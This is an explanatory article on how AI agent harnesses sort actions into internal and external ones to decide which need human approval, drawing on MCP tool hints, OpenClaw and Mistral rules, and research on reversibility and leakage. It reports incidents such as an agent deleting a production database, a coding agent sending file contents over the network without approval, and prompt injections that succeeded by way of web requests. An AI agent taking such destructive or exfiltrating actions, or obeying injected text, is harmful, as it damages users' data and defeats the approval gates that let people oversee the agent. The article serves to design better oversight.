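# Sorting AI agents' actions by their side effects to decide which need human approval

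## What does it mean to call an agent's action internal or external?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Most people who use agents want to approve some steps but not all, so a common instruction divides the steps into internal and external actions. The agent may take internal actions, such as drafting a text or saving a note, without asking, but it must ask a person before taking external ones, such as sending an email or publishing a post.

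An internal action should change nothing outside a stated boundary, while an external action has effects beyond it. Which kind a particular action is depends on what the software does after the model chooses it, so it helps to follow one request from start to finish.

### From a request to a change in the world

Suppose a supplier writes to the owner of a small shop that a part now costs 4.20 euros. The owner wants to accept the price and record it, so they tell an AI agent to "reply to the supplier and note the new price".

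The model cannot open a mailbox or write to a disk. All it produces is text. Around it runs the harness, an ordinary program that gives the model the owner's request along with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of those tools. Many harnesses use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. In the format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call carries the tool's name and its arguments, so the reply to the supplier might look like this:

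```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "supplier",
    "body": "Thank you. We accept the new price of 4.20 euros."
  }
}
```

At this point nothing has happened outside the model. The harness reads the call and either refuses it or passes it to the program that runs the tool. If the call goes through, the program sends the message to the supplier's mailbox, and the model gets back a short text such as "sent" before choosing its next step.

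The whole request probably takes three calls. One reads the supplier's message and returns its text. Another writes the figure into a price list in the owner's project folder and returns "saved". The last sends the reply.

A side effect is any change or signal that an action causes beyond the value it returns. "Saved" is a returned value, and the new figure in the price list is a side effect. "Sent" is a returned value too, and the message now in the supplier's inbox is a side effect, one that is much harder to take back. (The definition includes signals because an action can alter no record anywhere and still let an outsider learn something.)

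Someone has to state the boundary between inside and outside before side effects can be sorted into internal and external. If the owner draws it around the project folder, writing to the price list is internal and sending the reply is external. If the owner draws it around the whole company, an email to the bookkeeper is internal too. If the price list were a shared spreadsheet that customers can open, writing to it would be external under either boundary.

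A gate is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. It usually sits in the harness, between the model's tool call and the tool's execution. It can be a fixed rule (such as allowing writes to the project folder but holding outgoing mail), a second model that judges the call, or a person. Sign-off is a person's approval of one specific action before it takes effect. For example, the owner sees a reply accepting a supplier's price and approves that message. A standing permission to send mail is looser because it covers messages nobody has written yet.

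A tool can also request a confirmation or a missing detail from the user during a call. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, the tool returns the request, and the harness repeats the call with the user's answer attached (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Why anyone sorts actions at all

Two simpler policies are to ask a human about every action or about none. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, UCLA researchers Wang, Li and Tian (2026) describe the consequences of each. They reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026.

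Asking users to approve every action wears them out. According to Wang and colleagues, one request to a coding agent, such as "refactor the authentication module", can set off dozens of questions, one for each file write, shell command and outside call, and the developer has to interrupt other work to answer each one. They write that users turn into "OK-button machines". Experimenters have measured this fatigue. It arises because there seems little point in reading the next question when nearly every one deserves a yes.

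When an agent never asks for approval, the person doesn't find out about a harmful action until the damage is done. Some products have a mode that skips every approval, and others allow everything until the user restricts them. Wang and colleagues attribute every public incident in their collection to allowing everything by default. In one, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025. They trace the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live data during a development task.

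Sorting actions lets people focus their limited attention on the ones that matter most. Anthropic reports, in figures the survey cites, that its coding agent Claude Code asked users for permission 84% less often once it could act inside a sandbox without asking. A sandbox is a walled-off environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. The figure does not measure how many of the skipped requests a careful user would have refused.

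Developers disagree about how often agents should ask for approval. According to the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol, users who build autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while enterprise users want a richer vocabulary for describing what each tool does.

### OpenClaw's rule

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that works with its user's files, calendar and messages. It takes standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. In April 2026, the "External vs Internal" section of the project's template for that file let the agent read files, search the web, check calendars and work within its workspace freely. It required the agent to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts, before doing "anything that leaves the machine", and before doing anything it was uncertain about. The boundary between internal and external is roughly the edge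 of the computer. In the shop owner's case, the agent would write the price note immediately and hold the reply for approval.

A July 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template* had the same rule, but the project had replaced it by late November. The current template lets the agent freely do "anything the user asked for", expressly including sending messages, emails and posts. The agent asks first only about "public or outbound actions the user did not request." It can now send the reply to the supplier without asking first, because the owner requested it. The heading is unchanged, but the test now depends mainly on whether the user requested the action rather than on where its effect lands.

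Both versions deal with damage separately, under "Red Lines". The earlier text forbade running destructive commands without asking. The later one has the agent confirm destructive or irreversible actions that the user did not ask for. Both recommend moving a file to the trash over deleting it. Both also list work that the agent may do on its own initiative, including tidying its memory files, updating documentation, and "commit and push your own changes". Pushing copies changes to another repository, usually one on a different machine.

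The template's rules are text for the model to follow, and nothing in the template itself can stop a tool call. Wang and colleagues classify such rules as "self-compliance" and also find them in the instruction files of the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. OpenClaw also has configuration lists of the tools each agent may and may not use, which the software enforces.

### Four hints in the Model Context Protocol

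MCP leaves harness developers to draw their own line between internal and external actions, and they can use its small vocabulary for describing tools to do so. The program that offers a tool is called a server, and the part of the harness that connects to it is called a client. Since a March 2025 revision, a server has been able to attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool.

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do when it is true |
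|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, beyond mere additions | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with an open-ended set of outside entities | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

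The second and third annotations matter only for a tool that is not read-only. For the fourth, the Model Context Protocol's schema gives the example of a web search tool, whose world is open, and a memory tool, whose world is closed. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, which is documentation for C# programmers, defines the first more strictly. Under its definition, a read-only tool has no side effects beyond using computing resources, and it does not create, update or delete data "in any system".

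Applied to the shop owner's request, the annotations distinguish actions that a two-way split groups together. The tool that reads the supplier's message should be marked read-only. The tool that writes the price should not, and its other annotations depend on how it writes. Overwriting the old figure is destructive, though repeating the call changes nothing further. A tool that instead adds a line to the end of the file destroys nothing, but a repeated call leaves two lines. The email tool is open-world, and a second call sends a second email. A server's developer could still reasonably mark it as non-destructive, since sending a message erases nothing, and a client that warned only about destructive tools would then send the reply without a warning.

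The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. If a tool has no annotations, a client should assume that the tool modifies things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the open world. Making the annotations optional simplified work for server developers, but the protocol's maintainers concede that, as a result, many servers ship without any and clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults. The maintainers also note that the meaning of "external" depends on the deployment. It might mean anything beyond the local machine, or anything outside a corporate network.

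A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The rule came out of the protocol's original review, where Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked what a client could do with a flag it had no reason to trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The compromise was to make all annotations hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them, since it may have more or less information about the server. According to the maintainers, most clients trust a server if the user installed it. For anything that needs a guarantee, the maintainers point developers to network controls and sandboxes.

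The July 2026 revision reworked much of the protocol, but Model Context Protocol (2026) lists no changes to the four hints. The specification is less strict about human approval than about trust. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call, that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, and that they show the user a call's arguments before sending it to the server.

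### Mistral's rule for connected tools

Mistral, a French AI company, makes an agent called Work that connects to services such as Gmail, Slack and GitHub. According to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, Work stops for approval before an action that touches an external system, and the rule covers "anything that creates, modifies, sends, posts, or deletes". The user can choose Continue to approve that one action, or Always allow to approve the function for the rest of the session. Decline cancels the action, and Work then skips the step or asks how to proceed.

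Mistral sorts each connected service's functions into interactive ones, which change or send something, and read-only ones, which retrieve information. With Linear, a tool for tracking software tasks, Save Issue and Delete Customer are interactive, while Get Issue and Search Documentation are read-only. Users can let any function run without asking for approval. Mistral advises them to keep interactive functions on manual approval until they trust the connection, and considers read-only functions usually safe to approve in advance.

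Mistral draws the line between Work and the services connected to it, so even a private page on one of those services counts as external. Work would wait for a click before sending the owner's reply through Gmail. It would also wait before adding the price note if the owner kept the price list as a page in Notion, an online workspace. Either version of OpenClaw's rule would let its agent write the same figure to a local file without asking.

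The user has to approve an action before it runs because trying to stop it later may not work. Work has a stop button, but Mistral does not guarantee that the button will interrupt a running action, and tells users to consider an action done once it has reached the external system.

### What fifteen products ask about

Of the 21 products in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 15 pause the agent during a run and ask a person to decide. The survey relied on public documents, so it may have missed mechanisms that companies do not disclose, and its findings date from April 2026.

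Most of the 15 ask for approval of single commands or calls. Claude Code, which has its own permission tiers, asks by default for approval of each shell command, and Manus, a general-purpose agent, for approval of each terminal command. ChatGPT Actions, a feature that connects ChatGPT to other services, asks for approval of each call to an outside service. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, bases the approval request on the tool being used, regardless of the specific command. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of a plan and later for a review of the resulting code changes.

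Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comes closest to having a literal boundary. It runs operations inside its sandbox automatically and asks the user before running one that would reach outside. Google's Gemini CLI asks the user to approve a specific expansion of its limits. Microsoft's Agent Framework supports a different trigger, where the agent refers an action to a person when its own confidence falls below a threshold. Depending on the design, the shop owner could be asked three questions, or just one about the plan, or just one about the email.

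Approval prompts also differ in the responses they offer. The simplest offer only allow or deny. The most common design also lets the user save an "allow" for the session or permanently, and each saved answer adds to the actions that will run without review. LangChain lets the user edit the arguments before approving, so the owner could correct the price in the reply without starting over. Cursor gives administrators four levels (allow, warn, require further verification, deny), and Devin and Microsoft's framework accept written comments along with a decision.

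The information shown to the person at that moment varies just as much. Some prompts amount to "Allow this action?" with no context, so the owner would have to guess the recipient and the price. Others show the raw command, an explanation of the risk, or a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after the change. Wang and colleagues found that prompts for file edits and whole plans show the most detail. Prompts for individual commands, which make up most of daily use, typically show one line of raw text.

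## Is the line between internal and external coherent?

Developers disagree about whether a web search is internal or external. Both versions of OpenClaw's template let the agent search the web without asking, but the Model Context Protocol's open-world hint covers web search and not memory. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server*, a guide for developers who connect tools to ChatGPT, follows the protocol and adds that a tool can be both read-only and open-world.

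OpenAI and Outreach, which sells software for sales teams, disagree about whether a tool that works only within a private account is open-world. OpenAI's guide lets a developer treat such a tool as closed-world if it stays within one account or workspace, even if another company hosts that account. Outreach's *Tool Annotations* classifies all of the company's tools as open-world because they reach Outreach's backend. A tool that looks up a customer in an Outreach account would therefore be closed-world under OpenAI's guide but open-world under Outreach's. OpenAI's own documents also differ, since its review rules for submitted apps require the open-world hint on any tool that interacts with external systems or accounts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the hint with emails and social media posts, so a developer who learned it there might not think to apply it to a search.

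Such differences change what a person has to approve. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools from 20 MCP servers on a five-step scale from "no effect" to "irreversible", then worked out which rating each tool's hints would imply. The two ratings differed for 118 of the 481 tools with usable hints. For 61 of those, the difference changed whether the agent would need approval. An agent relying on the hints would use 20 tools without the approval required under Waghmare and Sufi's ratings, and would ask for approval to use 41 that didn't require it. Ten tools that they rated irreversible had a read-only hint.

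Their ratings are not definitive either. They drafted the ratings with AI assistance, and when Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving AI suggestions in batches, only 75 stayed the same and nearly all the others went up. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

Many tools have no hints to disagree about. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the hints of 98,291 tools from reachable servers in the official MCP registry and found that 26% had none. A single publisher supplied 45% of the 98,291 tools, all fully annotated, and without it the share with no hints rises to 47%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of a smaller sample of 2,766 tools.

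### Five questions behind one word

People who sort actions usually want to know more than the location that "internal" suggests. The word mixes at least five questions: where the change happens, who can observe it, whether anyone can undo it, whose authority it uses, and when it takes effect.

The line between internal and external is hard to draw for software. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) divides an agent's actions into internal ones, such as reasoning, and external ones, which touch an environment. Its distinction depends largely on control. The live Wikipedia site is external because other users may change it, while an offline copy that only the agent can write to counts as internal memory. Control is a good guide to what might surprise the agent but a poor guide to what might leak, since the operator of a rented server could read a diary that only the agent can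 write to.

Sorting actions by who can observe them gives different results from sorting them by where their effects occur. A web search changes no record that the shop owner cares about, but the search company receives the query. If the owner is wondering whether a supplier is about to go bankrupt, the query alone reveals this concern.

Whether anyone can undo an action depends partly on who has observed it. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact undo: there is a full record of the earlier state, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer that the buyer then withdraws. The withdrawal cancels the offer but doesn't reverse what the supplier has already done.

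Undoing an action also gets harder with time. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and somebody else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all four test files. A merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved that work, but when both edits touched the same line, the merge had to stop and leave the file unchanged. Whether closing a browser tab could be undone depended on the browser and the kind of text field. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. None of the three restored text in a richer editor.

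Classifications also differ on whether sending a message belongs with deleting something. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) sorts tools into pure, read, write and destructive, where destructive means that the change cannot be undone. It counts either sending a message or deleting something without confirmation as a violation, whereas the Model Context Protocol's destructive hint can leave email out.

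OpenClaw's current rule relies mostly on authority, especially whether the owner requested the action. Authority can also be used up. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns of agents that restart and repeat an action under a permission they have already used. For example, an owner's approval of one payment does not cover a second.

Timing matters because some effects can be delayed. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that holds back the effects it can delay, and all irreversible ones, until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. Without a delay, an agent can act too early. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, a company sends a job offer while approval is pending, and the approval never comes.

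The table below sorts eight everyday actions by all five questions, with the boundary drawn around the owner's computer. It assumes ordinary settings. If the project folder were automatically copied to an online drive, for example, the second row would look more like the fourth.

| Action | Where is the change? | Which outsiders can observe it? | Can the owner undo it? | Whose authority does it use? | When does it take effect? |
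|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a note to the agent's memory | On the computer | None yet | Yes, until a later step acts on it | The agent's access to its workspace | When a later step reads it |
| Overwrite a price in a local file | On the computer | None | Yes, if a copy exists | The owner's access to the file | At once |
| Search the web | In the search company's records | The search company | No | The owner's internet connection | At once |
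| Save a draft in an online mailbox | On the mail provider's server | The mail provider | Yes | The owner's mail account | When someone sends it |
| Email a supplier | In the supplier's mailbox | The supplier | No, though a correction can follow | The owner's name | At once |
| Move a meeting in a shared calendar | On the calendar provider's server | The people invited | The entry, but not the plans people changed | The owner's account, and a claim on other people's time | At once |
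| Push code to a shared repository | On another machine | Everyone with access | Partly, since others may have copied it | The owner's repository account | At once, and again if it starts an automatic build |
| Schedule a public post for Friday | On the scheduling service's server | The service, then everyone | Until Friday | The owner's public name | On Friday |

Overwriting a local price and emailing a supplier are easy to classify because most of the columns give the same answer for them. A rule can settle the other six, which are harder, by using a single column, as OpenClaw's did first with location and later with authority, but it then gives no protection against the risks in the other columns. A rule based on location would hold a harmless draft for approval and let a note through without it. A rule based on whether an action can be undone would let the agent schedule a public post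 on Monday without approval, and the owner would have until Friday to notice.

### Would outsiders notice if the harness skipped the action?

Of the five questions, the one about observation comes closest to what people mean when they worry about an effect getting out. Programming-language theory makes the idea precise by calling two pieces of code observationally equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes the observable behavior of any program that uses them. The test below adapts that idea in a way that none of the schemes above does, so it is new and has no track record.

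An action is internal, for a given boundary, a set of outside observers and a time limit, if those observers would have seen the same thing had the harness skipped it. In symbols,

$$\text{view}(a;\, r) = \text{view}(\text{skip};\, r)$$

where *a* is the action, *r* is whatever the agent does afterwards, and the view is everything that the chosen observers see beyond the boundary before the time runs out. Language models choose their words partly at random, so "the same" has to mean that each possible view is equally likely in both cases.

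When the harness skips an action, it still gives the model the value that the action would have returned, and it changes nothing else. If the action was saving a file, the model receives "saved" although the file is unchanged. This ensures that the test measures only side effects. Without the returned value, every useful read would count as external, because an agent that never saw the supplier's message could not answer it.

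The test explains some of the disagreement among developers. A web search is external if the search company is one of the observers, but internal if the owner worries only about suppliers and customers, who can't see the query. Looking up a customer in a hosted account is external only if the company that hosts the account counts as an observer, which is roughly the point on which Outreach and OpenAI's guide disagree. A post scheduled for Friday is internal if the time limit is Thursday and external if it is Saturday.

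The skip test leaves out two things that people also want from the line between internal and external. First, it measures only what goes out, and people also want the line to cover danger coming in. According to the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, the open-world hint is about what a tool's output might carry back as well as where the tool reaches. Second, the test misses damage inside the boundary. Deleting the owner's only price list counts as internal until a customer notices, so a harness would still need a separate rule about destruction.

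### A note of one bit

The time limit causes the most trouble, as a small example shows. Suppose the agent keeps a file that holds either 0 or 1. One step writes a 1 to the file, and a later step reads it and accepts the supplier's price only if it finds a 1.

```
start    note = 0
step A   note := 1
step B   if note = 1, send "We accept" to the supplier
```

The supplier is the only observer. Here is what they receive, depending on which steps run:

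| Steps that run | Note at the end | What the supplier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | Nothing |
| A only | 1 | Nothing |
| B only | 0 | Nothing |
| A, then B | 1 | An acceptance |

If the time limit ends as soon as the step under test has finished, step A is internal, because the supplier sees nothing whether or not it runs. Step B, judged from the starting state, is also internal, because the note holds 0 and B sends nothing. But if both run, the supplier gets an acceptance, so two internal steps together have an external effect. Someone who checked each step of the agent's plan separately before approving it would have found nothing to object to.

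A gate could wait to classify B until just before it runs. By then the note holds 1, so B is plainly external and the gate can stop it. That helps, but the decision to accept the price came from step A, which nobody reviewed.

If the limit is long enough to cover every step the agent might take later, step A becomes external because B is one of those steps, but so does nearly everything else. Whenever a later step can read a change, such as a saved preference, a renamed file or the order of items in a list, a possible step could read it and send a message that depends on it. The only changes that stay internal are those that nothing can read again, such as overwriting a file with the text it already held or creating a scratch file that the harness destroys before the next step. An owner who applied this version would have to approve almost every action, which sorting was supposed to avoid.

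A compromise would count only the steps that the agent is likely to take. This would require predicting a language model's behaviour, and for memory the prediction is not reassuring, because agents save notes in order to act on them. Some notes are much closer to instructions than to private thoughts. OpenClaw's current template, for example, has the agent record its user's preferences as directives beginning with words such as "Always" or "Never", and the model may receive those files at the start of a session.

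### The line as a working default

One reply is that the line need not be exact. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* takes roughly this view, and lets practitioners choose any framing that is consistent and useful. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives a reason to be lenient about internal actions. An agent's context (the text it is working from) is always reversible, because the harness can cut it back to an earlier point, whereas changes to the world are only partly reversible.

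Cutting back an agent's context undoes an internal action as long as nothing outside has come to depend on that context. It does not recall a sent email or remove a saved note, which stays in a file for the next session.

More generally, a default works if the actions it misclassifies are rare and do little harm, and if nobody is trying to exploit them. Prompt injection, in which text in a document or web page steers an agent away from its user's request, breaks the last condition. Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and counted where different rules would have paused it. In 29 of the runs, an attack had succeeded and they could link its success to a particular action.

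A simple rule that asked for approval before writes and let reads through would have stopped 18 of those 29 actions. A stricter gate, which treated a web request as a possible leak once the agent had read any data, would have stopped all 29. The count fell back to 18 when web requests were reclassified as ordinary reading, so the whole difference came from the one type of action that developers can't agree how to classify. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter gate made only nine more approval requests than the simple rule (1,904 against 1,895).

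These figures don't predict how many attacks either rule would stop in practice, because the 29 runs are a selected subset, the model is old, and a replay can't show what an agent would have tried after a refusal. The figures do suggest that a default can be a reasonable starting point and still fail in the cases an attacker would target.

### Checking the message instead of the note

A better reply is that the note matters but doesn't need approval, because it can reach the supplier only through a later step. The agent can write any note as long as something checks the sending step. This would spare the owner many approval requests.

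The line between internal and external works only if every action that sends information out is checked first. In the table above, that includes the web search, the calendar change and the pushed code as well as the email. The check also has to be able to catch errors. Under OpenClaw's current rule, an incorrect note could change the price in a message the owner requested, and no person would see the message before it was sent.

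The check also needs to cover where the message's contents came from. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain an API key (a password for software), summarises the failures, writes a note about the repair, and prepares a message to the team. Each step is routine, but the key may have passed from the log through the summary into the message, and a person who sees only the message may not recognise it.

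Cordon handles this by making local changes in a temporary copy and holding outgoing messages until it has examined the whole chain. Chen and colleagues tested it on 45 risky workflows. Cordon stopped all 45 before the harmful effect, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built those checks themselves, so 14 in 45 is not a measured rate for any actual product. Still, the result is evidence that checking only the last step is much weaker than checking it together with its history.

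A harder problem arises when a message is wrongly never sent. Suppose a 1 in the file means "already answered", and the agent writes it by mistake. The later step reads the note and sends nothing, leaving the supplier waiting for a reply. The skip test counts the note as external, since the supplier would otherwise have heard from the shop, but a gate on outgoing messages has nothing to examine. For this response to succeed completely, something would also have to check the agent's decisions not to act, at least where somebody is expecting an action.

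### Caches and other effects nobody can see

The remaining reply is that some effects are harmless because no one can observe them. For example, a program that stores the result of a slow calculation to avoid repeating it changes its own state, but nobody minds. Software researchers studied this case long before AI agents existed, because they had a similar sorting problem. They wanted to let programmers call functions inside checks on a program, and a check must not alter the program it checks.

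Barnett, Naumann and colleagues (2006), in *Allowing State Changes in Specifications*, proposed a standard called observational purity, which allows a function to have side effects if its callers can't observe them. This is looser than the obvious rule of allowing only pure functions, which have no side effects. Cok and Leavens, in *Extensions of the theory of observational purity*, considered that rule too conservative because some ordinary Java functions that test whether two objects are equal keep hidden caches. Formally, observational purity requires that a check using the function be equivalent to `skip`, the command that does nothing. The skip test above is based on this idea.

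Barnett and colleagues encountered the same problem as in the one-bit note. In their example, a function `f` slowly computes a result the first time it receives a given input, saves it in a private table, and looks it up afterwards. Callers get the right answer either way, so a call to `f` inside a check can be skipped unless the program later calls `leak`, a function that returns the number of entries in the table. Calling `f` first can change the number that `leak` returns.

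Their repair restricts the functions that can read the table and puts no limit on time. Two states of the program count as equivalent if they look the same from outside and every entry in both tables is correct. Given equivalent states, each function with access to the table must return equivalent answers and leave equivalent states behind. `f` meets this requirement, but `leak` fails because two correct tables can have different numbers of entries. If every function passes, a standard theorem extends the equivalence to any program built on top of them, so steps that can be skipped individually can also be skipped together. *Checking Observational Purity of Procedures* (Arora, Komondoor and Ramalingam, 2019) presents a way to verify the property for procedures that keep private caches of this kind.

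This resolves the dilemma, but only for a few of an agent's effects. It doesn't work for the agent's memory, because a language model reads the notes stored there in order to change its behavior. In the terms of the 2006 example, the model acts as a `leak` function, and it can also send email.

Files are also difficult because other programs can detect a new file. The theory depends on languages such as Java and C#, where one part of a program can't detect that another part has created a new object. Barnett and colleagues point out that the argument would fail in a language that lets programs inspect memory addresses. A shared folder is more like such a language, since any program with access can list its contents.

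Even a cache can be visible to someone. If an agent keeps copies of web pages, the supplier sees no difference, but the operator of a website gets one visit instead of two. The copy may also be out of date. OpenJML, a tool for checking Java programs, requires functions inside checks to be deterministic and free of side effects, but fetching a live page is not deterministic. Barnett and colleagues also ignore memory use and power consumption, although a company that rents out the computer can measure both.

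Some effects still qualify as internal. An index that speeds up searches of the project folder is harmless if only the search tool can read it and searches always return the same results with or without it. Barnett and colleagues also allow a log file, provided the rest of the program never reads it. An agent can easily break that condition, because diagnosing a fault usually starts with reading the logs.

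## How do actions treated as internal end up changing the outside world?

Applied strictly, the skip test classifies very few of an agent's actions as internal. Developers and users classify many more that way, usually by each action's purpose. They describe reading a page as fetching information, drafting as leaving text for its author to return to, and reviewing as only looking. Each description can be accurate and still omit what other software does next.

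In known cases, actions treated as internal changed the outside world in different ways. Sometimes the request for information itself caused the change. In other cases, a program processed a text before anyone sent it, a later session read a saved note, a saved file ran, a second agent made the change, or the boundary was not where people had told the agent it was.

### Requests that carry information

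To read a web page, a program sends the server a request that shows which page somebody wants, when, and from what network address. A rule that treats reading as internal is based only on what comes back. When the shop owner's agent checks the supplier's online catalogue, it changes none of the owner's records, but it probably adds a line to the supplier's server log.

Every request in HTTP, the protocol that connects browsers to servers, names a method. GET retrieves a page, POST submits data, and DELETE asks the server to remove something. An early text of HTTP/1.1, reproduced in Connected's *Safe Methods*, reserved GET for retrieval and called it safe. Browsers could then present the other methods differently to alert users before they did something risky.

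thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* quotes a more careful definition from RFC 7231, a later version of the standard. A safe method is "essentially read-only", meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change of state on the server. The server may make one anyway, but then the client did not ask for it and is not accountable for it. RFC 9110, which keeps this notion of safety, replaced that version in June 2022, according to IPFYI's *RFC 9110*.

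A "safe" request can therefore still change something on the server, and the label only establishes who is responsible for that change. The definition also doesn't cover disclosure, so a request can reveal a secret and still count as safe.

In 2005, Google's Web Accelerator relied on the rule that GET requests should be harmless, and some people lost data. The program loaded linked pages in advance to make browsing seem faster, sending a GET request for each link it followed. But some web applications, including Backpack by the software company 37signals, had put actions behind ordinary links. In a post that Gruber (2005) quotes, Jason Fried of 37signals complained that the program was in effect clicking every link on the page, including "delete this" and "cancel that". It also ignored the pop-ups that asked users to confirm a deletion. According to eWeek, a few users complained about deleted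 accounts in Backpack and Basecamp, another 37signals product.

On ImperialViolet (2005), a Google employee described an early website with a "Delete this page" link at the bottom of every page. Google's web crawler followed the links and emptied the site. The owner wrote to Google asking for it back, and staff recovered the pages from the crawler's stored copies.

Google and the site developers each had a defense, though deciding who was right would not have restored anyone's account. Google's program had only followed links. The developers had departed from the standard, but Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that its wording was only that GET "SHOULD NOT" take actions, a phrase that internet standards define more loosely than a ban.

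eWeek reported that 37signals blocked the accelerator and that Google planned to advise the affected sites and work on its own fix. The lasting fix is for sites to accept changes only through methods such as POST. A site can also require confirmation on the server, so that no client can skip it.

The Model Context Protocol's read-only hint has the same two problems as HTTP's GET method. It depends on the tool's developer to label the tool correctly, and even a correctly labelled tool may send data out. In 2025, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, versions of Claude Code before 1.0.4 could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking for approval, because the list of commands treated as safe was too broad.

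The fix is to treat all network use as sending, whatever its purpose. OpenAI lists network use among the actions that may require Codex to ask the user. The cloud version of Codex can go online during a setup phase to install software. The system then removes any secrets the setup needed, such as passwords, before the agent starts work, offline by default. The agent then has less to leak and no ordinary way to send it. But it also can't check a supplier's catalogue, so an owner who needs current prices has to allow some requests. The stricter gate that Waghmare and Sufi replayed is a compromise, because it treats web requests as suspicious only after the agent has read data.

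### Text that other software processes

A draft or a reply seems internal because nothing happens until a person reads it. Software often reads it first.

Chat services such as Slack and Discord fetch any web address that someone posts so that they can show its title and a picture. If an agent answers a question in a private channel and includes a link, its owner may think that only colleagues can see the answer, but the service contacts the linked site as soon as the message appears, even if nobody clicks. Willison (2024) warns in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that this request could carry private data to an attacker who had manipulated the agent.

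The fix is small because Slack lets an app switch off previews for the messages it posts. Willison credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger with pointing out this option. But the setting covers only that app's messages, so a colleague who copies the link into another conversation may trigger a preview there.

Autosave has a similar effect without any attacker. An online editor that saves continuously sends each version to its provider, and anyone with the document open may see a sentence that the agent is about to delete. If the shop owner's agent writes "we could go up to 4.60" and then deletes it, the supplier may still find it in the version history if they have access to the document. A folder that syncs to other machines can spread an unfinished file in the same way. An agent can avoid both problems by drafting in a local folder that doesn't sync and copying over only the finished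 text. Where that isn't possible, the gate should treat the first save to a shared document as sending it.

Even a preview on the user's own machine can change files. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from a user of aider, a coding agent, who wanted to review a patch before applying it. The option to show differences modified the files, and adding the dry-run option, which is supposed to change nothing, produced no patch. Nothing left the computer, but the user couldn't get the proposed change without its effect. A workaround suggested in the discussion of the report has the agent edit a temporary copy, as the Cordon system does.

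### Notes that outlive the session

Saving a note to memory can determine a message sent a moment later, as in the one-bit note example, even though it looks like the safest thing an agent does. When memory persists between sessions, the effect may come weeks later, and someone other than the person whose work produced the note may trigger it.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe a research group that shares an agent. One scientist runs crystallography experiments with it, and the agent learns the scientist's preferred methods and parameters and saves them in the group's knowledge base. When someone else later asks what the group has been doing, the agent summarizes the notes and reveals the first scientist's unpublished work.

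This scenario has no attacker, and each step would pass a reasonable check. Saving a preference is useful, reading a shared file is routine, and answering a colleague's question is appropriate. Bhattarai and Vu blame the design, in which the agent saves whatever improves its performance and nothing marks which saved information is safe to share. They offer the case as an illustration and don't measure how often such leaks happen.

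They also classify memory differently from OpenClaw, whose agent may tidy its memory files without being asked. They list the ability to act externally as one ingredient of a dangerous agent, and their examples of it include writing to persistent memory, sending emails and modifying databases.

Part of the fix is to separate the stores, so that a note from one person's session can't appear in another's. But a research group may share an agent so that its members can benefit from one another's experience, and separate stores would take away that benefit. Bhattarai and Vu would instead put a label on each note and check it before the note moves. This keeps the shared store, but somebody has to decide what each label permits.

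For an agent with a single user, leaks to colleagues matter less than notes that steer the agent's later decisions. A note such as "always accept this supplier's prices" works as a standing permission, although the harness stores it as an ordinary file. The harness could reasonably ask for approval when the agent saves such a note, and let through notes that only record facts. The distinction isn't clean, since a wrong fact can also steer a decision. If each note includes its date and source, the owner can at least find out later why the agent accepted a price of 4.20.

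### Files that run later

Almost any rule classes writing a file inside the project folder as internal, on the assumption that the file will only be read. But build scripts, job schedules and settings files also contain instructions that other software carries out when it next runs, and those instructions can have effects outside the project. For example, even a harmless-sounding command like `make clean` does whatever the project's build file defines it to do.

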